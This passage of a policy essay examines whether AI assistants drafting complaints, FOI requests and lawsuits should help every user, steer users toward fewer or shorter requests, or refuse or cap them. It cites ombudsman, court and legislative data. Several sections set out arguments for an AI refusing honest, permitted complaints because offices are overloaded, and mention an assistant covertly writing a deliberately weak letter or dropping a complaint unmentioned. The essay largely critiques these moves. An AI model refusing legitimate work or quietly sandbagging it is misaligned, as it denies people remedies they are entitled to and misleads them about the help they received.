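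Even where no threshold applies, a separate letter may carry more weight. The Scottish Government's *Planning Advice Note 82* says that people who sign petitions may feel just as strongly as those who write, but that an individually considered letter can show this more clearly. Ipswich Council tells objectors that some committee members may give more weight to individual letters, though it adds that petitions can be valuable in communities that aren't used to writing to the council. The reason for preferring letters is weaker once an assistant can write three hundred different ones in an afternoon. But until a council changes its rules, an assistant that recommends a petition without explaining how the council counts it may harm the user's case, even though honest advice could well lead to more letters in Midlothian.

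A class action can bind people who never signed anything. In the United States, one or a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in a similar position, and a judge has to certify that the claims have enough in common. The named plaintiffs and their lawyers run the case. In a typical case about money, the other members receive notice and can opt out. Those who do nothing share in the outcome and generally can't sue separately over the same matter. Those who opt out risk missing the deadline to sue alone. In *California Public Employees' Retirement System v. ANZ Securities* (2017), the US Supreme Court ruled that a pension fund had sued too late, although the class action it left had begun in time.

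Offices can also group some submissions themselves. East Sussex County Council's *Stage 3* explains that its planning committee considers objections together where several people have raised the same matters. Staff must still read every objection, so this saves less work than a petition would, but everyone who responded gets a letter and can attend the meeting.

### An invented case with 500 tenants

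Suppose 500 tenants of one landlord object to the same heating charge (all figures here are invented). Each separate complaint takes an ombudsman's staff 3 hours. A lead case takes 40 hours, plus 15 minutes per tenant to check signatures and send out the result.

| How the ombudsman handles the tenants | Staff hours |
|---|---|
| 500 separate complaints | 1,500 |
| One lead case for all 500 | 165 |
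| A lead case for 450, separate complaints for 50 | 302.5 |
| The same, after a further 15-minute check of every tenant's facts | 427.5 |

The lead case cuts the work by 89%. But suppose 50 of the tenants also have faulty meters and have paid for heat they never received. If they stay in the group, the decision won't address their meters. If the lead complainant loses because the landlord set the charge correctly, they lose too, even though the charge wasn't their main problem. If she wins, they get the standard refund, which is probably too small for them. Overlooking the faulty meters saves the ombudsman 137.5 hours, which is less than three hours for each tenant who gets the wrong decision.

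If the ombudsman treats those 50 separately, the total is still about a fifth of the original 1,500 hours. Even if staff spend another quarter of an hour on every tenant to find out whose facts differ, the total stays below a third. Most of the saving comes from the 450 tenants who have the same dispute, so the ombudsman has little excuse for keeping the other 50 in the group. If those 50 discover the problem only after the lead case ends, they will have waited through someone else's investigation and may have missed the deadline for their own.

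On these figures, a lead case saves work only with 15 or more tenants. Separate complaints from five neighbours would take 15 hours of staff time, while a lead case for them would take more than 41. An assistant talking to one tenant usually can't tell whether she is one of five or one of 500, but the ombudsman and the local tenants' association are much more likely to know. It would make sense for the assistant to look for an existing group complaint or test case and tell her about it, rather than urge her to start one.

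### Advice not to file

Sometimes the best advice for a claimant is not to file, or not yet. The Queensland Ombudsman asks people to check that it has the power to deal with the agency they are complaining about. A tenant who hasn't finished her landlord's procedure will probably have to go back to it, and an assistant that tells her so saves her a wasted application. If her case looks hopeless, the assistant can tell her and explain why. A neutrally compliant assistant could also give this advice, since it concerns her own prospects.

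If the assistant instead advised her not to file because the office is busy, she would give up a possible repair and compensation so that other people could wait a little less. Davidson and MacAskill allow an AI to be slightly less helpful for the sake of others, but giving up a well-founded complaint about mould is more than a slight loss. The people in the queue would gain at her expense. Whether that is worthwhile overall depends partly on how strong her case is compared with theirs, and the assistant can't see their cases.

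Advice not to complain would also deter the wrong people, since a considerate tenant might well drop a complaint while someone with a weaker case and fewer scruples went ahead. Lesley Horton of the Property Ombudsman told The Negotiator that legitimate complaints should not "face unnecessary barriers". She was explaining why the Ombudsman won't require people to declare AI use, but her point seems to apply at least as strongly to an assistant that talks people out of complaining.

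### Paternalism and divided loyalty

Suggesting a shorter letter to spare the Ombudsman is not paternalistic by the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's definition, though critics of steering may call it that. Dworkin defines paternalism as interfering with another person's liberty or autonomy, without her consent, because one thinks this will be good for her. An assistant would be paternalistic if it withheld the tenant's letter to spare her the stress of a dispute. When it suggests a shorter letter, it acts for the good of other people, and an open suggestion hardly interferes with her liberty.

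Steering can be a nudge, however. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein define a nudge as a way of presenting choices that predictably changes what people do without forbidding any option or significantly changing their economic incentives. It must also be easy and cheap to avoid. If the assistant produces a one-page draft and offers a longer one on request, many users will keep the first draft simply because it came first. Thaler and Sunstein mainly defend nudges that leave people better off by their own standards. The short draft meets that condition if it helps the tenant. If the assistant chose it only to help the Ombudsman, it would still be a nudge, but this defence would not apply.

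The better objection is the trust argument for neutral compliance, which is that an adviser who steers people for the sake of others has divided loyalties. A house buyer who learns that her surveyor was also trying to please the seller complains that she relied on advice given partly for someone else, not that he thought he knew what was good for her.

Disclosure answers part of this complaint. Thaler and Sunstein adopt a "publicity principle" from the philosopher John Rawls, under which a government should not choose a policy that it could not or would not defend in public. An assistant can meet a stricter version by giving its reason in the conversation. It should not make a suggestion that works only if the user doesn't know the reason for it.

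A shorter draft passes the test easily. A tenant who is told "I've kept this to one page so the caseworker can find the dates, which also saves them time" has no reason to feel used. The informal route also passes if the assistant adds the deadline for a formal complaint. A joint complaint passes only in some cases. If the assistant explained that it would save work but that the Ombudsman might not look at her own bedroom, the tenant would probably decline, and she would be right to. Residents with a broken communal boiler might happily agree after hearing the same explanation.

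An assistant can advise a claimant not to file when the reason concerns her own case. If the reason is the queue, it would have to tell her something like "Your complaint looks reasonable, but the Ombudsman is busy, so I'd leave it." Few people with mould in the bedroom would accept that. To persuade them, the assistant would have to give a different reason, such as a pessimistic estimate of their chances, and Davidson and MacAskill's priority for honesty rules this out.

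The test can fail because people in a hurry accept drafts without reading the explanation. Omissions are also harder to disclose than suggestions. Davidson and MacAskill examined a version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, that forbade the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, including through selective emphasis or omission. Quietly dropping the tenant's second complaint to save the caseworker time would seem to break that rule. A line under the draft would avoid the problem: "I left out the service charge and the two court cases. I can add either back if you want."

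## The case for refusing or capping some requests

Steering users towards fewer or shorter requests works only if they cooperate. Someone who wants to paralyse a council won't agree to send one request instead of fifty. Even a tenant who accepts a one-page draft adds a case to the Ombudsman's queue. People who favour limits therefore think an assistant should sometimes decline to write a letter, or stop after a certain number.

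### How a shared channel fails

Suppose an office can close 100 cases a week. If 95 arrive each week, it keeps up. If 110 arrive, the backlog grows by ten a week. After a year, a new claimant is behind 520 others and waits more than five weeks, and after two years the wait is more than ten weeks. Although demand is only 10% above capacity, the delay keeps growing for as long as the excess lasts, and it affects people with short, well-founded complaints as much as anyone else.

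Delays harm some people far more than others. A five-week delay matters little to a tenant disputing last year's service charge, but a great deal to one whose boiler has failed in December. The Housing Ombudsman prioritises high-risk cases, but staff have to read a submission before they know it is urgent, and the boiler may not be mentioned until page nine. Other offices have deadlines they can't move, such as election offices, which can't postpone polling day to clear a backlog. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, describes how national groups that denied election results mobilised people to inundate local election offices with document requests before the 2022 midterms.

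The tenant's complaint delays the people behind her by less than an hour, but ten thousand such complaints written by one developer's assistant would take the Ombudsman about a year at its April 2026 pace. The developer could count these requests in its own records, which no tenant can do. It is hard to call the company a bystander when its product wrote all of the complaints, even if the blame for any single answer is difficult to settle.

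The case for limits can overstate the danger. Schmitz and colleagues found that the strain on public services has been moderate so far, and they consider acute operational collapse unlikely, partly because governments can quickly add fees and other obstacles. An advocate of limits would reply that these measures are also a kind of failure, because they shut out the poorest claimants. If capping a few heavy users prevented a fee for everyone, most claimants would be better off.

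### Six grounds for refusal

People who argue for limits often conflate six reasons for refusing a request, most of which would apply even if the office had no backlog.

| Ground for refusal | What is wrong with the request | Does the ground depend on aggregate burden? |
|---|---|---|
| No factual or legal basis | It asks for something the claimant has no right to | No |
| One person's duplicates, made to look like many people's | It misleads the office about how many people agree | No |
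| False identity | It speaks for someone who never agreed or doesn't exist | No |
| An avowed aim of tying up an office | The sender wants the delay, not the answer | No, the stated aim is enough |
| Sheer volume from one sponsor | Possibly nothing | Yes, but only on that sponsor's share |
| An ordinary request to an overloaded channel | Nothing | Yes, entirely |

A claimant with no basis for her claim may be lying or mistaken. If a tenant says her bedroom is dry but she wants compensation for mould, the assistant should refuse, as it would with any fraud. If she sincerely believes landlords must repaint every year, it should tell her that she is probably wrong. A lawyer would have to turn down a frivolous claim, but an assistant that has heard only one side should be slower to do so. A letter that gets the law wrong may still contain a worthwhile request. The ICO's *Freedom of Information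 (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from the UK's information regulator, tells public authorities that a request can be valid even if it refers to case law that doesn't exist.

Disguised duplicates and false identities both appeared in 2025, when Southern California's air quality regulator was considering a plan to phase out gas appliances. Government Technology reports that more than 20,000 comments against the plan came through CiviClick, which sells an AI-powered advocacy platform, and that a public affairs consultant took credit. According to Canary Media, several messages came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. Staff contacted 172 of the named commenters, and few replied. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026), an analysis of a bill on AI and public participation, cites a Los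 Angeles Times report that at least three people said they had not written to the regulator. These denials show that some comments were false, but they don't establish how many were.

Even one forged comment would have been wrong, however little else staff had to read, because it attributes a view to a resident who may not hold it. The board dropped the plan without being able to tell how many residents really objected. If all 20,000 people had knowingly signed, the campaign would have been legitimate, even though staff would have had just as much to read.

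A hostile aim is easy to recognise when the user states it, for instance by asking for "forty different information requests, so the clerk can't do anything else before the election". The assistant should refuse to write any of these requests. It should not infer this aim from a user's anger or politics, because people who distrust an office often have a sincere interest in its records. Determined users will soon learn not to mention their purpose, so refusing on this ground will mostly stop careless ones.

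A claims company with several hundred clients may have several hundred good claims. The complaint against it is that one organisation is taking up much of a shared channel and could reduce the burden by consolidating its claims. It therefore makes sense to count such requests by the office that receives them. The First Amendment Coalition, a Californian group that opposed the bill, pointed out that reporters and researchers may send a request to many agencies to compare their practices. An agency that receives only one of four hundred such requests has very little to complain about.

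The tenant with mould has told the truth, given her own name and complained once, and she wants a dry bedroom. The only reason to refuse her would be the number of other people who have complained.

### Where the law draws the line

In England and Wales, a judge can require someone who keeps bringing hopeless cases to get permission before filing another. Under the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 3C*, the earlier claims or applications must have been "totally without merit". After two such applications, a judge can make a limited order, which covers only the proceedings in question. An extended order also covers related matters and is for people who persistently file meritless claims. New Law Journal's *Practice* (2017) reports a High Court ruling that persistence requires at least three such claims. Only certain senior judges can make an extended order, which lasts for up to three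 years, though the court can extend it. The person can seek permission to appeal, and can still file a claim if a judge named in the order agrees.

The burden on other people helps to justify these orders. Kitzinger (2026), writing about the Court of Protection, which makes decisions for people who lack mental capacity, mentions savings for the court and more local authority time for people with "genuine grievances". But the test is the litigant's own record, so a judge can't restrain someone with a good first claim because the court has a backlog.

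The UK's freedom-of-information law comes closer to a rule about aggregate burden. A public authority can refuse a request if it estimates that finding and extracting the information would cost more than a set limit. The *Freedom of Information and Data Protection (Appropriate Limit and Fees) Regulations 2004* set the limit at £600 for government departments and some other bodies and £450 for the rest, which allows 24 or 18 hours of work at the prescribed £25 an hour. The authority can add up the costs of requests for the same or similar information if they arrive within 60 consecutive working days and come from one person or from people who appear to be "acting in concert or in pursuance of a campaign".

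Suppose ten residents organise a campaign and each asks the council for related records that take three hours to find. Each request would cost £75, but together they would cost £750, so the council can refuse all ten. If the residents had acted independently, the council would have to treat each request separately, although its staff would do the same 30 hours of work.

A separate power covers vexatious and repeated requests. The ICO suggests that authorities consider it when:

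- a request is excessively burdensome but the cost limit doesn't cover it;
- someone uses AI to keep asking for substantially similar information;
- someone uses AI to send requests intended only to disrupt the authority's work;
- someone uses AI to pursue matters that the authority has already told them are closed;
- campaigners use AI to send it large numbers of related requests.

The use of AI is not itself a reason to refuse a request. The authority decides first, but a requester can complain to the ICO and then appeal to a tribunal, sometimes successfully. Irwin Mitchell's *Key FOI developments from 2025* (2026) gives an example of "pushback" against the use of the power to refuse, a 2026 case in which a tribunal overturned an authority's refusal.

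California has gone further in writing rules specifically for AI. KALW's *New bill would allow local governments to disregard AI-generated submissions* (March 2026) reported state senator Christopher Cabaldon's view that AI-generated requests and comments were already overwhelming small local governments. The governor signed his bill, SB 1159, on 30 September. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), AI systems are not "persons" or "members of the public" under the state's main public records, open meetings and rulemaking laws. People may still use AI to take part, as long as the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". The law also bans knowingly using AI to falsely claim that a real person contacted an agency.

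The law's volume test sets no number, and the law doesn't say who applies it, so the agency that receives the requests will presumably decide first. The campaign group Oakland Privacy objected to an earlier version because officials would be judging whether comments were genuine without clear criteria, and that objection could still apply. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also noted that no agency was treating AI systems as people, so the bill's effect was unclear.

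A federal bill takes a milder approach. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026) would have agencies check, as far as possible, that a human submitted each online comment on a proposed regulation, and label mass comments, meaning large organised batches of essentially identical ones. It would not change how agencies consider mass comments, which it describes as a vital part of the process. A committee voted 24 to 19 in July to advance the bill, according to LegiScan's *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026).

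In 2023 the Brennan Center proposed letting agencies disregard comments and records requests when there is strong evidence that someone used bots to send them deceptively. The Center would exempt drafts people write with AI's help and form letters real people endorse, and it wants senders to receive notice and a chance to appeal. It also warns that AI detectors have misclassified the writing of non-native English speakers, who may have particular reason to use an assistant.

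These rules and proposals depend on a person's record, the cost or purpose of a request, links between requests, how many requests one person sends, or deception about who sent them. None would let an office reject the tenant's honest first complaint because strangers have also complained. A private company doesn't have to follow the same tests when it chooses what to help with, but refusing her because of the queue would be stricter than any of them.

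### Refusals by the model and limits on volume

A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests. The provider that runs the model, or an operator that builds a product on it, such as a claims app, can also cap the number of requests. Training is better suited to problems that appear in the conversation, such as a user's plan to forge her neighbours' names, because counting requests wouldn't reveal the forgery. But the model usually can't detect from a single conversation that the same account has produced 600 complaints since Monday, so a cap is better suited to limiting volume.

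Users can find out about a volume limit more easily than about a model holding back. The provider can publish the limit and show a message such as "You have used two of your three complaints to this office this month". A model can refuse just as openly, but it can also write a deliberately weak letter without warning, and the user may never notice.

A counter also treats people more consistently than a model's judgement, which might refuse a tenant who asks for "a complaint to the Ombudsman" and help another who asks for "a letter about my damp bedroom". But a single limit for everyone can be crude, because a volunteer at an advice centre who completes thirty benefit forms a week for thirty different people might reach it before a nuisance complainant does. The provider would need a way to approve higher limits for such users. It would also need a way to recognise complaints, which could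 mean scanning letters about illness, debt or domestic violence to see whether they count.

A user who thinks a volume limit is wrong can ask the company to review it, and a reviewer can look at the account and raise the limit. A user who disagrees with a refusal can argue with the model, but the model may answer differently the second time for no good reason, and the company may never learn about the case. Neither process is as independent as a judge or tribunal.

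Refusals and caps are both fairly easy to evade. A user can rephrase a request or leave out the detail that got it refused, and someone who reaches a limit can open another account or switch to a competitor. The receiving office is better placed to limit requests because it gets all of them, whichever assistant wrote them. Schmitz and colleagues recommend that governments build digital identity checks into their most exposed services, which would let an office enforce a limit per claimant automatically.

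The law firm Trowers & Hamlins advises that word limits may also be lawful if public bodies apply them consistently and transparently. It says these bodies should first assess how the limits would affect people who rely on AI because of a disability or because English is not their first language.

### Early and late claimants

Suppose a developer decides that its assistant will stop drafting complaints once the Ombudsman has 20,000 open cases. The tenant asks on Monday and gets her letter. On Tuesday the total passes 20,000, and the assistant refuses her neighbour, who has worse mould and a baby with asthma, only because she asked a day later.

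Defenders of limits can reply that all scarce services have to turn someone away, and that a doctor's surgery with a full list also favours people who registered early. But the neighbour would fare better in an ordinary queue than under a limit on AI help. If she files late, she waits longer, and staff may move her forward when they read about the baby. When an assistant refuses to help her and she can't write the complaint alone, she may never join the queue.

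The developer could replace a first-come cut-off with a lottery, which would remove the advantage of asking early but would still turn away people with strong cases. Selecting by urgency would be fairer, but the assistant would have to compare each user with people whose files it can't see. Its information may also be out of date, so it might still refuse requests in autumn because an office was overloaded in spring, even if the office had since hired more staff.

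This objection seriously weakens the case for refusing requests based on how long the queue is, but it hardly affects the other grounds for refusal. A forged comment is just as objectionable in a month with few comments. A limit of three complaints a year gives everyone the same allowance whenever they start, although people still have to choose which problems to complain about.

### People without other help

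Refusals mainly affect people who can't write their own letters. Caps add a less obvious problem, because people in trouble often deal with several offices at once. A woman who loses her job and then her home may need to write to the benefits office, the council, her former landlord and her children's school within a month. An overall cap of three letters would stop her from writing to all four, but it wouldn't affect a well-off neighbour with one planning objection.

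A better cap would count only repeated requests to the same office about the same matter, as the 2004 Regulations combine only requests for similar information. It could also exempt replies to the office's own questions, since a claimant shouldn't lose her case because she reached the cap halfway through. California's legislators added the clause allowing people to use AI for their own participation partly to protect people whose disabilities would otherwise keep them from taking part. They still made it subject to the test of ordinary volume, so someone whose disability or circumstances require unusually frequent contact may have to argue for an exception.

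### Other tools

Schmitz and colleagues note that several providers offer text generation for free. A user refused by one assistant can paste the same request into another, so a refusal may save the office very little work, depending on how many people file anyway.

Whether users can get the same help from a competitor matters much more for some grounds for refusal than for others. A developer has a good reason not to help forge a resident's signature even if a competitor will, just as a printer can refuse to print counterfeit tickets that another printer would accept. But the only reason to refuse to help with an honest complaint is to spare the office work. If most users go elsewhere, the refusal spares it almost none, and the people it does stop are likely to be those who didn't know where else to go.

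Advocates of limits could answer that the large providers should act together. A common rule would be harder to evade, though people could still run open-weight models on their own computers. It would also leave claimants with fewer alternatives if it were wrong.

### Private control over public remedies

A company that limits which complaints its assistant will help with gains some power over who can use a public remedy, and the company may have an interest in the result. For example, a user might want to complain to a data protection regulator about the company that made her assistant. If the regulator had a backlog, the company could cite it as a reason not to help, and she could not tell whether the company was protecting the regulator or itself.

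Companies already affect access through their prices and free message allowances, and would still do so if their assistants never refused a request. But a general allowance doesn't single out complaints. A developer that wanted to cap complaints could reduce the risk of abuse by enforcing only limits that a legislature, court or public office had already published. If the Ombudsman announced that it would consider one complaint per household at a time, the assistant could tell the tenant this and offer to save her second complaint for later. The Ombudsman would then have to defend the rule to residents, who could challenge it in court.

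## How large the burden is and how many of the new requests have merit

Limits on complaints are easier to defend the more AI has added to an office's work and the fewer of the new requests have merit. There is fairly good evidence that requests are rising, weaker evidence on how much of the rise comes from AI, and little evidence on how many of the new requests have merit.

### The 84 suspected cases of flooding

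Schmitz and colleagues made the widest search so far, covering 13 areas of government, from health services to information requests, in each of 12 countries. A language model with web search suggested the 2,288 candidates, which were services that AI might be flooding. Models then researched the candidates and criticised the findings in up to five rounds, and Schmitz made the final decision on each case.

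A case had to meet three criteria. AI had to have a specific and plausible way of making the service easier to use. An official statement or another good source had to show a matching change in demand, and a rising graph alone was not enough. The public body itself or a reputable outside source also had to attribute the change to AI. This left 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions.

Officials pointed to AI in 58 of the cases, while only outside sources did so in the other 26. In 87% of cases, the mechanism was a language model making legally sophisticated text easy to produce. The team classed 50 cases (60%) as increases in the number of requests and 76 (90%) as increases in their complexity, with 42 in both groups. In 34 cases, including South Korea's electronic system for civil claims, requests became longer or more complicated without a recorded rise in their number. In only eight did the number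 rise without a recorded rise in complexity. Since officials recognise AI more easily in long letters than in short forms, the collection may overstate how much more common increases in complexity are.

The design can't show how common flooding is. Dividing 84 by 2,288 does not give a rate, because a language model drew up the list of candidates, and a flooded office that never mentioned AI in public would have failed the third criterion. It also can't show that AI caused the surges, because a case qualified only if somebody already believed that it had. Schmitz and colleagues reply that any other explanation would require officials in many countries to have made the same mistake independently. This argument has some merit, but those officials have all read similar news stories about AI. Only 25 of the cases include yearly figures.

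News reports have been less careful. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* reports a warning that authorities will soon run out of capacity, although the researchers call the effects so far moderate. *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article based on a TechCrunch report, states that most of the 84 cases were roughly flat until 2022 and then rose ever faster. The yearly figures cover only 25 cases, too few to show a trend in most of the 84.

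### German social courts

Germany's social courts hear disputes about benefits, pensions and health insurance. Schmitz and colleagues cite a press report that some of these courts largely attribute a 55% rise in caseload in 2025 to AI. Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026) records a smaller rise in new cases that year, of 13.4% to 10,850. Urgent applications, in which someone asks for a provisional ruling before the full case is decided, rose by 53.2%, from 705 to 1,080. The 55% may well refer to urgent applications rather than to all cases.

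Other courts also reported increases well below 55%. Lawsuits rose by 9.3% across North Rhine-Westphalia, the state that includes Duisburg, according to Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026). Landessozialgericht Berlin-Brandenburg (2026) reports increases of 15.6% for Berlin and about 9% for Brandenburg, and Sächsisches Landessozialgericht's *Steigende Verfahrenszahlen an den Gerichten der Sächsischen Sozialgerichtsbarkeit* reports 8.2% for Saxony. Hesse had the largest statewide rise, at almost 20%, and the trend continued in early 2026, according to Sozialgerichtsbarkeit Hessen (2026).

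These increases followed a long decline. North Rhine-Westphalia's courts received 89,384 lawsuits in 2018, 60,671 in 2024 and 66,308 in 2025. The German welfare association VdK (2026) points out that disputes between hospitals and health insurers inflated the 2018 peak, which makes it a slightly unfair comparison. But VdK also counts 182,099 fewer new cases nationwide in 2024 than in 2010, and thinks that people have lost confidence in the courts. If so, some of the 2025 claimants may be people who would have sued ten years earlier but had since given up on suing.

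The Duisburg court has reasons to suspect AI. The surge in urgent applications began in the second half of 2025, many applicants had no lawyer, and judges kept finding invented judgments in very long submissions. But the court's report also mentions another possible cause. A regional authority had changed its practice on paying for assistants for children in nurseries, and most of the resulting disputes reached the court as urgent applications. Urgent applications about basic income support rose by 45% in 2025, to 728, but that was still well below the 1,273 the court received in 2016.

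The court has coped so far. Its average lawsuit took 13.65 months in 2025, down from 14.8, and its backlog grew by 4.4%. New cases per judge rose by 21%, but about a third of that increase was because the court had fewer judges. Case counts leave out the hours judges spend reading. NRV (2026), an association of judges, points out that courts must examine AI-written submissions carefully even though parts are irrelevant or false, and warns that claimants could wait longer as a result.

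### Complaints in Britain and the United States

Rosenbaum, in *Generative complaints*, used information requests to obtain three years of monthly figures from a dozen British complaints bodies, including the Housing Ombudsman. The figures fluctuated but generally rose. None of the bodies seemed to have formally analysed AI's role in the increase. Rosenbaum would be surprised if AI had played no part, because popular chatbots readily explain how to complain, name the right organisation and offer a draft.

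When figures rise at many unrelated services at the same time, the rises probably have a common cause. AI is one possible cause, and people becoming more willing to complain in general is another. A jump at a single service can have a mundane cause. The Pensions Ombudsman's figures fell in mid-2023 because its online form was unavailable, then rose sharply when the form returned.

Much of the other British evidence consists of staff impressions. The ICO's *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026) relies on what request handlers told the regulator. Lewis (2026), in *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI*, describes a Welsh council whose annual report noted a rise in complaints about social services that were probably written by AI. Staff are well placed to notice a change in style, but they can't tell whether someone would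 have complained without AI.

The Housing Ombudsman's caseload is forecast to be nearly six times as large in 2025-26 as it was in 2020-21, but AI's share of that growth is very hard to estimate because two other possible causes date from around the time ChatGPT came out, on 30 November 2022. Two months earlier, the government had removed the "democratic filter", a rule under which tenants had to go through an MP, a councillor or a tenant panel, or else wait eight weeks, before the Ombudsman would take their case. Then, in November, a coroner concluded that mould in a Rochdale housing association flat had killed two-year-old Awaab Ishak, and the case was in the news for weeks. Either event could have brought in thousands of complaints on its own. The size of the increase also depends on what is counted. Сизов gives figures of 2,600 complaints in 2022 and just over 7,000 in 2025, which are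 far below the Ombudsman's forecast of over 13,000 accepted cases and probably describe a different stage or period.

Сизов also reports a fivefold rise since 2022 in complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the American regulator for lenders and credit agencies. Most of these complaints concern credit reports, and credit-repair firms were sending in template complaints long before ChatGPT. Rosenbaum mentions an American study that found signs of AI text in 18% of complaints to the Bureau. If that share still held after a fivefold rise, the complaints without such signs would have grown about fourfold. Either most of the growth has causes other than AI, or detectors miss a great deal of AI help.

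### People who sue without a lawyer in US federal courts

The best figures come from American federal courts, which publish records of every case. Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) covers more than 4.5 million civil cases filed since 2005, excluding prisoners' cases and organised mass litigation. For about two decades, around 11% of these cases involved people without lawyers. The share rose to 14.5% in the 2024 fiscal year and 16.8% in 2025. The number of such cases averaged about 23,000 a year up to 2022 and reached 41,490 in 2025. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) gives a newer count of 29,323 for 2026 as of May.

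Two features of the rise fit AI well as an explanation. First, almost all of it came from people suing without a lawyer, whose cases nearly doubled to 39,167 in 2025, while cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer became slightly rarer. Second, it was concentrated in certain kinds of case. Shah and Levy split 86 case types into two halves by how often people had gone without a lawyer before AI. The share without a lawyer barely changed in the half where this had been rare, such as patent disputes, but rose steeply in the other half, which includes civil rights and foreclosure cases, where much of the work is writing a clear account of what happened.

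They also ran an AI-text detector on 200 randomly chosen complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The share it flagged then rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. This shows that AI text is spreading through the courts, but the sample includes complaints by lawyers and has too few by self-represented people to show how many of them use AI.

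Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy overlooked economic hardship. Household debt has grown, and people who fall behind get sued and can't afford lawyers. This would explain an increase in defendants without lawyers, but the increase was in plaintiffs. A second suggestion better fits the increase in plaintiffs. In 2025, the federal government cut back enforcement of consumer and civil rights law, which may have left people to sue for themselves. That could have added to the 2025 figure, but the share had already jumped in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024.

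Another objection in the response is that nobody had benchmarked the detector on legal text. The detector falsely flagged only one of 800 older complaints, which largely resolves the concern about false positives, though few of those complaints came from people without lawyers. If the detector misses text that users have reworded, the true share is higher.

Shah and Levy do not claim to have shown that AI caused the rise. Everyone got access to the same tools at the same time, so there is no comparison group without AI. In *The New Pro Se*, a separate study of about 2.8 million filings, Cohen-Sasson (2026) found that the share of plaintiffs without lawyers rose from 11.3% before ChatGPT to 16.9% afterwards. The rise was gradual and accelerating, as one would expect if people were slowly learning what the tools can do.

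Shah and Levy measured the burden on courts by counting docket entries, the items in a court's log of a case, such as motions, replies and orders. They counted only entries from the first 180 days of each case and left out cases too new to have lasted that long, so that unfinished recent cases wouldn't look shorter than older ones. By the second quarter of 2025, cases involving people without lawyers produced 158% more entries per court than before AI. Entries per case rose by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, which implies that the number of these cases rose by nearly 90%. When both sides had lawyers, entries per case also rose, by 23%.

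Cases took no longer to finish than they had before the pandemic, so the courts seem to have absorbed the extra work up to that point. But the figures count a scheduling notice and a 60-page motion as one entry each, so they don't measure how many more hours judges worked.

### What a falling success rate would mean

The case for capping or refusing requests would be much stronger if the new claimants rarely deserved to win. Comparing success rates before and after AI can mislead here, because the rate can fall even as more people win what they are owed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a benefits office receives 1,000 appeals a year and claimants win half of them. Then AI assistants make appealing easier, the number of appeals doubles, and the success rate falls to 35%. If the office decides every appeal, claimants win 700 instead of 500, so 200 more people get what they were owed.

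If the first 1,000 claimants still win half the time, the newcomers win only 20% of their appeals. The office has to examine five new appeals for each extra success, compared with two before. At three hours an appeal, each extra success takes 15 hours of staff time instead of six. That seems reasonable for a disability benefit worth thousands of pounds a year, but not for the refund of a £10 charge.

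All this assumes that the office can decide 2,000 appeals a year. It may have staff for only 1,000.

| | Before AI | After AI, office decides every appeal | After AI, office still decides 1,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals received | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Success rate | 50% | 35% | 35% |
| Appeals won in the year | 500 | 700 | 350 |
| Appeals lost in the year | 500 | 1,300 | 650 |
| Appeals waiting at the end of the year | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

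With no extra staff, fewer people win in the first year than before AI, although more deserve to. About 350 good appeals are stuck in the queue, which grows by 1,000 appeals a year. To get back to 500 successes a year, the office would have to decide about 1,430 appeals, 43% more than it does now. Defenders of neutral compliance can point to the middle column and advocates of limits to the last one, even if they agree on how many appeals have merit.

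The fall to 35% could also have other causes. Perhaps the newcomers win 30% of their appeals and the original claimants now win only 40%, because their assistants obscure good points with invented law. In that case, better drafting would help more than fewer appeals. Or the office may be rejecting sound appeals because its staff are rushed, which would mean that the overload is lowering the rate and that the rate is a poor measure of merit.

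A court's overall success rate also depends on its mix of cases. At the Duisburg court, 33.4% of all lawsuits succeeded at least in part in 2025, but only 17.2% of those about basic income support did. If AI mainly helped people bring more basic income support cases, the court's overall rate would fall even if each type of case succeeded as often as before.

### The success rates that courts have published

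In American federal courts, the mix of outcomes in cases without lawyers has changed surprisingly little. Shah and Levy looked at such cases that ended within 180 days. Settlements rose from roughly 390 a quarter before AI to over 900 by mid-2025, and dismissals by a judge from about 1,200 to over 2,500. Settlements went from about 20% to 23% of all outcomes and dismissals from 60% to 63%, while outright losses fell from 19% to 13%. The number of people who got something from their case therefore seems to have more than doubled, without a fall in the share who did.

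This is encouraging for those who want assistants to help everyone, but a settlement doesn't prove that a claim had merit, since a company may pay a small sum to settle a weak one. The 180-day limit also leaves out long cases. Outright wins stayed below 1%. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Levy calls them "very, very, very rare" and thinks it's unclear whether people are getting more justice.

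Cohen-Sasson compared complaints that looked AI-written with others from the same period, flagging them by a combination of even sentence lengths, words that AI models overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Among finished cases where the plaintiff had not used a standard court form, judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the rest. The flagged complaints nevertheless looked more professional, because they contained more legal citations. Plaintiffs with flagged complaints did not clearly win less often, but only 47 of their cases had a clear judgment, and they won about three of those.

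Flagged complaints made up roughly one in six of the finished cases in this comparison, so the gap would raise the overall dismissal rate by little more than one percentage point. That is consistent with the nearly stable outcomes Shah and Levy found. The gap doesn't show that AI made any complaint worse, because people with weak cases have more trouble finding a lawyer and may be more likely to turn to a chatbot.

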